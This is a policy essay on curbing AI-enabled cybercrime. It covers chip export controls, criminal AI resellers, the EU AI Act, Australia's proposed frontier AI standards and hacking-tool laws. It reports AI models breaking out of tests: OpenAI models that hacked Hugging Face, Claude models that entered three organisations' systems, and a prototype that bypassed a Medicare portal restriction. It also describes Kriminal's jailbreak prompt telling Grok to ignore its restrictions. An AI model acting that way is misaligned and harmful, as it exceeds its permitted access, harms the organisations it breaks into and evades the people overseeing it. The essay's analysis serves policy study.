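American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but many rented access to the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations.

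The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, so the government tried to get a similar result without it. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters they needed licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, even outside China, but let existing data centres keep running. By then, hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached such companies abroad, according to an industry source cited in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

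On 16 November BIS released a much broader rule, which took effect three days later. It applies when a data centre outside the United States gives companies from China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence. The data centre's operator may need one too, even if it bought the chips years ago and only later took on a Chinese customer. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

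The rule limits computing power to 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) rates an H200 at about 15,832, so it takes 758 to exceed the limit. The 11 chips that hold a 3-trillion-parameter model use about 1.5% of the limit. A customer could run 47 copies of the model on two servers each and stay below it.

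The limit is more of an obstacle to training. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. A training run that achieves 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption, completes about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. The largest released Chinese model took roughly 2 × 10²⁵, so repeating that training just below the limit would take about two years. Splitting the training across several rented data centres wouldn't avoid the limit, because the rule adds up the capacity of any that share work as a single system. A company could still use separate data centres to run separate copies of a finished model.

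Chip sellers must also obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers customers who train models for restricted companies or supply models to them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These checks make it harder to hide behind a shell company, but they require the seller to investigate people it has no contract with.

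The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 chips in Malaysia without a licence might therefore rent them in Virginia. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on what it does with the chips, so an American criminal could rent any number of them abroad without triggering it.

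Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. BIS has a stronger argument for controlling the original export of a chip than for licensing a foreign company that rents out a chip it already owns.

### Megaspeed

The Singapore company Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to find out who uses exported chips, even when they are shipped in very large numbers. It grew out of a Chinese gaming business and rents out computing from data centres in Southeast Asia to customers including Alibaba. Thairath Online, citing customs data, reports that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 136,000 units.

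American investigators suspected that some of the chips had gone on to China, which Megaspeed denies. Smuggling them would clearly have broken the export rules. But Chinese companies could also rent the chips in Malaysia, which American rules appeared to allow. BIS now argues that a rule from 2023 already prohibited sales to a data centre that mainly served a Chinese company, and has told violators to report themselves. Businesses that relied on the earlier understanding have good reason to object.

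The investigation began in 2024, and Commerce officials asked for Megaspeed's sales records in May 2025 (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). The department did not add Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, after members of Congress and the Treasury secretary had publicly criticised the delay. One of the six was Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary that had lent money to Megaspeed's business in Malaysia. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

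How much the listing adds is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that it would have almost no effect because it lacked a designation that extends such listings to chips made abroad with American technology. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that officials normally refuse licences to listed companies. That answer is convincing for advanced chips, but the listing does not affect those already in Megaspeed's data centres.

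The government took about two years to list a company with 136,000 chips, while open-weight models catch up with closed ones in 4 to 7 months. Officials would be much less likely to notice a hacking group with two rented servers.

### Should cloud companies identify their customers?

Customer identification could reach smaller users. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with hacking. The proposal had still not been adopted when President Biden left office a year later. In June 2026 two members of the House introduced a much less demanding bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

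Identity checks give police a name to investigate after an attack and make it harder for someone whose account was closed to open another. They are much less useful for spotting an attacker in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that a cloud company has a million customers, of whom 100 are criminals. If a check catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 90 criminals and about 10,000 honest customers, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people flagged are criminals. Any check for something this rare has the same problem.

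Criminals can also use somebody else's identity. Help Net Security describes MONST3R-AI, an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid account with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The provider may have properly checked the account holder's identity, but that person is the victim and pays for the attacks. The seller said the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which the security company Bitsight could not verify.

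Poison Claude, a service that resells access to Anthropic's models, exploits free trial credits. Its operators advertise that they send each request through a pool of cloud accounts and charge 5 to 15% of the official price. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that the service had 881 users. Stricter identity checks before a company hands out free credits would make this business harder to run. They would affect far fewer people than checks on every cloud customer and would save the company money on credits.

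### Kriminal and the resale of lawful models

Kriminal's operators advertised it as an unrestricted AI service for criminals. Paid plans started at $12.99 a month, and users could ask it to write exploits. ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, investigated the service and found that the operators had built almost none of it themselves. According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, most requests went to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. A routing service, OpenRouter, supplied two other models. Google Cloud hosted the website, Cloudflare handled its traffic, and NowPayments took cryptocurrency without checking customers' identities. Kriminal also offered Anthropic's Claude, though ThreatDown could not tell how the operators got access to it.

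Each company saw only part of the business. NowPayments could see a payment but not what the customer had bought, and Cloudflare could see traffic but not its purpose. ThreatDown concluded that removing Kriminal would take about a dozen separate complaints, since no single company could act on the whole operation.

But a company can act usefully on partial information. Kriminal's operators added the same instruction to every request, telling the model to ignore its restrictions. That repetition should have been easier for xAI to notice than one suspicious question. Reselling Grok's answers also broke xAI's terms of use. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reports that it was not publicly known whether anyone had acted against the accounts.

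If xAI closed the accounts, the operators could open new ones or rely more on Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, the models they already used through OpenRouter. Both models have published weights, so the operators could also run copies on rented servers. Their customers would probably get a worse product, which is a limited gain.

Criminal services share suppliers, which makes joint action more promising. SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* reports that the same lawful companies kept appearing behind Kriminal and three similar services. If one company passed on what it found, the others could close several accounts at about the same time. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *Infosecurity Europe*, wants model providers, payment processors and hosting companies to coordinate in this way. She also warns that sellers keep several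 sales channels, so a customer who finds the website closed can still buy through Telegram.

Some criminals are already leaving hosted services. Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026 and found that mentions of open-weight models had risen sharply. But posts are a weak measure of what people use.

### Model hosts and payment companies

In July ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean someone has removed the model's trained refusals. People and programs downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. That figure doesn't show how many people used the models or how many committed crimes with them. Writers and penetration testers also want models that don't refuse.

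The site could remove every model with such a label, but uploaders choose the labels and could drop them. It could test models before listing them, which would catch more but cost a lot and affect many lawful uploads. People who already had copies would keep them, as they did when ARTEX was removed from GitHub. Removal would work best on a large model that few other sites could afford to host, and would do little about a 15-gigabyte file that anyone can post elsewhere.

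Payment companies have had more success against other kinds of online crime. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam e-mail and found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the medicines, fake luxury goods and software on offer. Sellers could replace a web address in minutes, but finding a new bank was slow. Pressure on a few banks could therefore disrupt many sellers at once.

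Kriminal's operators avoided this weakness by taking cryptocurrency. A government could require companies such as NowPayments to check sellers before processing their payments, which would at least make checkout less convenient. But a buyer can send cryptocurrency straight to a seller without a payment company, and these checks wouldn't stop people from getting ARTEX, since nobody has to pay for it.

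### What site blocking achieves

A court or regulator can also order internet providers to block a site. Providers can do this by refusing to look up the site's name or by dropping connections to its numerical address. Users can often get around both methods with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer elsewhere.

The best measurements of how well blocking works come from British orders against sites offering pirated films and music. Danaher, Smith and Telang found that blocking The Pirate Bay, a leading pirate site, in 2012 did little to reduce piracy, because users moved to other pirate sites or used VPNs. Blocking 53 sites in November 2014 worked much better. *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), by the same researchers, reports that visits to those sites fell by 90% without a rise in visits to other pirate sites, and that total piracy among the affected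 users fell by 22%. The film industry helped to fund their research centre, but the finding that the first block largely failed did not suit the industry's interests.

These results suggest that a government should block many criminal AI services at once. But people looking for a free film will often give up or pay for a legal service, whereas someone planning to make money from hacking has more reason to learn how to use a VPN. Blocking orders also affect only people who use the blocking country's internet providers. A British block on Kriminal would inconvenience buyers in Britain but have no effect on a buyer in Brazil who attacks a British hospital.

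Many websites share Cloudflare's IP addresses, so an order to block an address Kriminal uses could also cut off innocent businesses. In October 2024, an Italian system for blocking pirated football broadcasts briefly blocked part of Google Drive. Blocking by domain name is more precise but easier to evade.

### Costs for lawful users and allies

Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt rents 800 H200 chips to the research arm of a Chinese carmaker. The November rule would require an American licence, although the work has nothing to do with hacking and German law may allow it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that companies financing such a data centre may be affected too. German officials may dislike an American chip seller collecting information about the data centre's customers for the US government.

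Israeli companies that design advanced chips face a more immediate problem. According to Holland & Knight, these companies cannot qualify for one of the two approvals that let factories supply their chips without a licence, so they face disruption unless they already have the other. Allies that lose business this way have more reason to look for chips without American technology, which would eventually weaken the control.

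These costs are hard to justify as part of a consistent effort to keep computing power from China. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse H200 sales to Chinese buyers. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to them, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Still, the number approved was over a thousand times what a Chinese company could rent abroad under the new limit.

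Another part of the November rule could make defence harder. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), American-headquartered companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. If a Brazilian hospital wanted two H200 servers to check its own software with Kimi K3, its supplier would need a licence. The hospital could rent the same chips from an American cloud company in Brazil without waiting for a licence, but it would lose the privacy of running the model on its own machines.

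## Mandatory safety standards for foreign developers

Rules on chips, hosting and payments put pressure on the firms a developer relies on. A government can also regulate a foreign developer directly by requiring it to meet national safety standards in order to do business in the country. The EU does this for AI models, and Australia announced in November 2026 that it would do the same. How well this works depends on how much the developer wants customers in that market.

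### How the EU's law covers companies abroad

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to any developer that places a general-purpose AI model, such as Claude or Kimi K3, on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Free distribution counts as placing a model on the market, as sales do, if it is part of a commercial activity.

Before offering a model in the EU, a developer based elsewhere must normally appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm inside the EU that officials can contact in the developer's place. The representative keeps the model's technical documents and answers officials' questions. It must resign and tell officials if it believes the developer is breaking the law. But any fine falls on the developer, so officials can't seize the representative's assets if the developer doesn't pay.

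The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add others. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign. The Code names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess. This risk covers models that could enable large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding flaws automatically or reducing the skill an attacker needs.

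A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that limit, adds safeguards and sends the Commission a report. The Commission can challenge the company's judgement, but the company does not need its approval to release the model. A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act.

### Does the open-source exemption cover Chinese models?

The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork and from appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption therefore gives little relief to developers of the models that matter most for hacking.

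Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so by the usual rule of thumb its training would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a leading model. Moonshot's licence also has special terms for large companies, and under the Commission's guidelines a licence with such terms is not open-source.

Moonshot probably has the same legal duties in the EU as OpenAI, but the Commission has different options if Moonshot ignores them.

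### Fines and withdrawal

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on one another. The office can demand documents. If those are insufficient, it can test the model, with access to the source code. If it finds a violation or a serious risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

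The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion. For any company with a turnover above €500 million,

*maximum fine ÷ EU sales = 3% ÷ share of the company's sales made in the EU.*

A company that makes a quarter of its sales in the EU therefore risks at most 12% of a year's EU sales, while one that makes only 2% of its sales there risks up to 150%. The rule gives companies with a large share of their sales in the EU a strong reason to comply, but it gives those with a very small share a strong reason to leave.

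A Commission order to withdraw a model is a serious threat when the model is hosted, because the developer can switch off access for every European customer. It would have little effect on published weights such as Kimi K3's, because Moonshot could not recall them.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that about 10 developers of the most advanced models got questions about security, and a larger group got them about copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies that she did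 not name.

EU bodies are also testing Chinese open-weight models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. They can do this without the developers' help because anyone can download the weights. It is therefore easier for the EU to find out what these models can do than to change what their developers publish.

The most advanced cases concern American companies. In the summer, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, and that the Office then sent formal requests. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur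 OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not fined anyone under these rules.

The companies have a good legal defence because the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

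That is a stretch if it means that a model enters the market by breaking into a European company's server. The Act's duty to reduce systemic risks gives the Commission a better argument, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. But that duty falls on companies that supply such models in the EU, so it would be hard to apply to a laboratory that had never offered Europeans anything, however much damage its escaped model did.

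Politics and staffing may limit enforcement as much as the law does. Soares reports that the AI Office's safety team has 38 people, and that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Another country's rules can also hinder enforcement. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that after the US export order in June, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again.

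The clearest European action against an open-weight developer came earlier, under data-protection law. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights.

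### The Medicare breach

Australia had no comparable law when an OpenAI model broke into one of its government websites. On 18 June 2026, while searching for health statistics, a prototype still in training bypassed a restriction on a portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that the model did not reach patients' medical histories, insurance claims or bank details.

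OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach occurred. It sent the news to a generic e-mail inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI later apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would legislate safety standards for frontier AI companies and create a regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties. Companies would have to keep their models secure during development and after release, manage serious risks, publish a safety framework, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and keep up with changes to the standards.

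The government has not yet published a bill, set the penalties or said exactly which companies the standards will cover. Information Age reports that ministers expect to give more details by the end of 2026 and go to parliament in 2027. A government review of the breach recommended considering a new criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent such harm.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the 84-day delay, because at least 44 days passed before OpenAI noticed what its model had done. Walayat Hussain, an AI researcher at the Australian Catholic University, proposed giving companies 72 hours to report. That would have brought the news forward by between one and five weeks, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. To shorten the rest of the delay, the standards would need to make companies monitor what their models do during training.

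The standards would also have to apply to the company, not just to the models it sells in Australia, because the model that broke into the portal was not on sale anywhere. Boston 25 News quotes the government as saying that the standards would cover all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. OpenAI clearly wants to, since it is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney. That project also gives Australian courts a local interest to enforce orders against.

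Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. It has A$30 million over four years, or A$7.5 million a year, about a sixteenth of what its British counterpart receives, so it will probably have to rely heavily on tests by others.

### California and Congress

The nearest American equivalent is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them write it themselves. Enforcement is easier for California than for Australia because many of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California.

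| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Australia's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or named by the Commission | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | "Frontier AI" companies, not yet defined |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Rapidly" |
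| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | "Significant", not yet set |

The largest Chinese model released by October 2026 used about twice the training compute of the EU's threshold (10²⁵ operations) but only a fifth of California's (10²⁶). California's SB 53 therefore probably does not cover any of the open-weight models that attackers have been using. It probably would not have required a report of the Medicare breach either, because most of the incidents it lists involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. Any report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

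Congress is considering a national law, the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her version would expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

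### Fining a company that isn't there

Suppose a developer has no office, staff, bank account or paying customers in Australia, but publishes an open-weight model that Australians download. The new regulator could fine the developer, and an Australian court might confirm the fine. To collect it, the regulator would need help from a court in a country where the developer has money. Most American states have adopted a model law on foreign judgments that leaves out fines and other penalties, and courts elsewhere are also generally unwilling to collect them for another government.

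The regulator could still act inside Australia by asking for powers to stop banks and government agencies from using the model, make local cloud companies remove it, or have the developer's site blocked. These measures would mainly affect honest Australians.

European privacy regulators have already tried to punish Clearview AI, a New York company with no presence in Europe. It built a face-recognition service for the police by collecting billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. European data-protection law covers foreign companies that monitor people in Europe, even if they sell nothing there, so on paper it reaches further than the AI Act.

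| Regulator | Fine on Clearview AI | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | 2022 |
| France | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision | 2022 and 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | 2024 |

EU countries have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million. Clearview told the Dutch regulator that it had no office or customers in the EU and that EU law did not apply to it. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, and said that European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines.

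Clearview did contest the British fine. A tribunal cancelled it in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign law-enforcement and security agencies, and the tribunal considered their activities outside the scope of British data-protection law. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. That ruling settled a dispute about Britain's power to make rules for foreign companies, but it did not help the regulator collect the fine.

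Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview in 2021 to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and delete those it had. In 2024 the regulator announced that it would take no further action, although it was unclear whether Clearview had obeyed.

People in the United States had more success. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave people whose faces were in Clearview's database 23% of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. The settlement resolved private lawsuits rather than a regulator's fine, but the main difference was that the court had power over the company.

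### 4chan and its hamster

The most recent test comes from Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires websites to protect their British users from illegal content and keep children away from pornography. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the act, fined 4chan, an American web forum, £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering its questions. It added £520,000 in March 2026, mostly because the site had no age checks. Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* (2026) describes further penalties of up to £800 a day until June, which could have added about £48,000.

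4chan has refused to pay Ofcom's fine. Its lawyer, Preston Byrne, responded with a computer-generated picture of a hamster. He argues in City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine* that the site operates only in the United States, where its conduct is legal and protected by the First Amendment.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, also sued Ofcom in Washington. On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Ofcom said the ruling recognised its right to investigate. But according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*, Contreras added that Ofcom would most likely have to enforce any British judgment in the United States. He said the forums could then defend themselves in American courts, but could not use those courts to attack Ofcom.

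Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, reads the ruling as a sign that American judges would reject Ofcom's fines. The judge did not decide that question, but the general rule against collecting foreign penalties supports Byrne's reading. In October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would eventually have to accept that it could not recover the money.

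Ofcom's wider record is mixed. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the political blog Guido Fawkes, which reported Dawes's evidence that companies had paid only two of 11 fines since March 2025. Four of the sites had reportedly blocked British visitors, and three had carried on unchanged. Ofcom had counted 16 fines on six companies by March 2026, so the two totals must have been counted differently.

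Other sites have complied. Nearly 80 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had introduced age checks by March, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*. Another pornography company introduced them as Ofcom was fining it £730,000 in September. Meta, X and TikTok have also fought the regulator, but in British courts, where they challenged its demands for data and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

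Companies that make money from British visitors have mostly changed their behaviour, while 4chan could refuse because it had nothing in Britain to lose. The unpaid fines are a poor measure of the law's effect because most of the sites that complied were never fined.

### Why leaving is worse when the product is a hacking tool

When a site blocks British visitors, Ofcom largely achieves its aim, because the law exists to protect people in Britain who use the site, and they can no longer easily reach it. Blocking users in response to an AI safety law would protect almost nobody from hacking. If a developer withdrew from Australia to avoid the new standards, attackers abroad could still use its model against Australians, who could no longer use it for defence.

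Safety standards protect a country from foreign attackers only if the developer also applies them to the version it offers in other countries. Companies often do this, because maintaining one version is cheaper. But Netscape sold two versions of its browser for years because American law restricted the export of strong encryption, and a company that runs a hosted model can easily use different safeguards for different countries. A regulator that wants protection from foreign attackers should ask how the model behaves for customers abroad as well as at home.

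In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-handling Llama models in the EU because it found the rules there too unpredictable. The licence for those models excluded people and companies based in the EU. People elsewhere could still download the weights, and a licence would hardly have deterred a criminal in Europe. The restriction mostly affected businesses that check licences before they use software.

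Companies are more likely to withdraw from Australia than from the EU. The EU accounts for about a sixth of the world economy and Australia for less than 2%, so a company gives up much less by leaving Australia. The government can reduce this risk by accepting tests and reports that companies already produce for the EU, which would make the extra cost of serving Australia small. It also hopes to persuade companies to train models in Australia, which it believes would give officials more "access and influence". A company with an expensive data centre in the country would also find it harder to leave.

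Developers that publish their weights may still have an interest in foreign markets. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe from data centres in Germany, and Z.ai offers its models through Amazon. The Commission could threaten to restrict that business if either company published a dangerous model without testing it. The threat would have to come before publication, and it would not work against someone like Autumn-27, the anonymous developer of ARTEX, who had no product to sell in Europe and could not be identified in an order.

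## Criminal law on hacking tools and their makers

Foreign regulators have little leverage over Autumn-27, but prosecutors can threaten prison. Dozens of countries criminalize making or supplying some hacking tools, even if the maker never breaks into anything. Penetration testers need the same tools, so under most of these laws guilt depends on what the maker or seller intended.

### The offence of supplying a tool

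Most of these laws follow the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, but not Russia or China. Article 6 requires members to punish anyone who makes, sells or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime and intends someone to use it that way. It expressly exempts work with another purpose, such as authorised testing.

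The drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could almost never prove that a program had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every program that a criminal could use, because only intent would then separate a criminal from a software company. As a compromise, they covered programs designed "primarily" for crime, which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools.

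Members may opt out of much of Article 6. The United States did so for programs that damage data or disrupt systems, and it has no general offence of supplying hacking tools. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a guide for Congress, listed trafficking in botnets (networks of hijacked computers) as something legislators might still want to make a crime. American prosecutors usually charge a supplier with helping customers commit their crimes.

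Britain went further than the treaty. Section 3A of its Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a program intending it to be used for hacking, or "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. The maximum sentence is two years. The program doesn't have to be designed mainly for crime, and the section has no exception for security testers. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether people widely use the program for lawful purposes. This partly makes up for the section's breadth, but the guidance does not bind the courts.

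Germany's section 202c, added to its criminal code in 2007, covers programs whose purpose is to commit a hacking offence. The director of a security company, a computer science professor and a Linux user challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court rejected their complaints because none of them faced a real risk of prosecution, but its reasoning narrowed the law considerably. A program that could be used for crime is covered only if its developer intended it for crime and that intent is outwardly visible, for example in the program's design or advertising. A tester who obtains real malware for a job the client has approved also commits no offence under the section, because he is not preparing a crime.

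The UN Convention against Cybercrime would extend the offence to more countries. Its Article 11 closely follows the Budapest Convention and keeps the exception for authorised testing. More than 70 countries, including Russia and China, signed it after it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it, and few had ratified it by early 2026.

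### An author and a seller

If a programmer publishes a free autonomous penetration-testing framework and criminals start using it, she has probably committed no crime in Germany, because neither the framework nor its description suggests a criminal purpose. The Budapest test would protect her for much the same reason.

In Britain, the criminal liability of someone who publishes a hacking framework depends on what she believed about how it would be used. She may have expected only honest testers to use it when she released it, but leaving it online is harder to defend once she has read that criminals are using it. The law therefore gives an author a reason to withdraw a misused tool, as ARTEX's developer did, although by then other people have copies.

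The word "likely" is also a problem for any popular tool. If one downloader in 1,000 is a criminal and 5,000 people download the program, the chance that at least one of them is a criminal is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Read literally, section 3A would criminalise almost anyone who publishes a popular security tool and understands these odds, although British prosecutors have not used it that way.

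A seller who advertises hacking tools to criminals can be convicted of a crime almost everywhere, because the advertisement is evidence of intent. In 2018 a British court sentenced Goncalo Esteves to two years in prison. He had sold a service that let criminals check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware. The American programmer Taylor Huddleston sold NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely, on a forum popular with hackers. He insisted at first that he had written it for lawful users, but in 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding computer intrusions, and he was sentenced to 33 months in prison.

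A seller who responds by advertising the same product as a testing tool and asking no questions is much harder to convict, unless investigators find messages in which he helps a customer with an attack.

### When nobody told the agent to break in

These offences do not fit a company whose agent breaks into a computer without being told to, since the company did not supply anything for use in a crime. Prosecutors would have to rely on the law against hacking itself, which in the United States is mainly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. AI agents now call that assumption into question, and he suggests Congress may need to act.

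The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is the main example. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models found a flaw in the only program connecting the test to the outside world, got out, and took about 17,000 actions in under two days. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports of the attack would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both Ohm and Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not bring a CFAA charge under the present law. Under the department's policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that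 made the access unauthorised.

Ohm's substitution matters because a company can be guilty of crimes its employees commit on its behalf. But that guilt depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains, and an AI agent isn't an employee. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* objects that using the model's own aims to supply the missing intent would in effect make the model a legal person.

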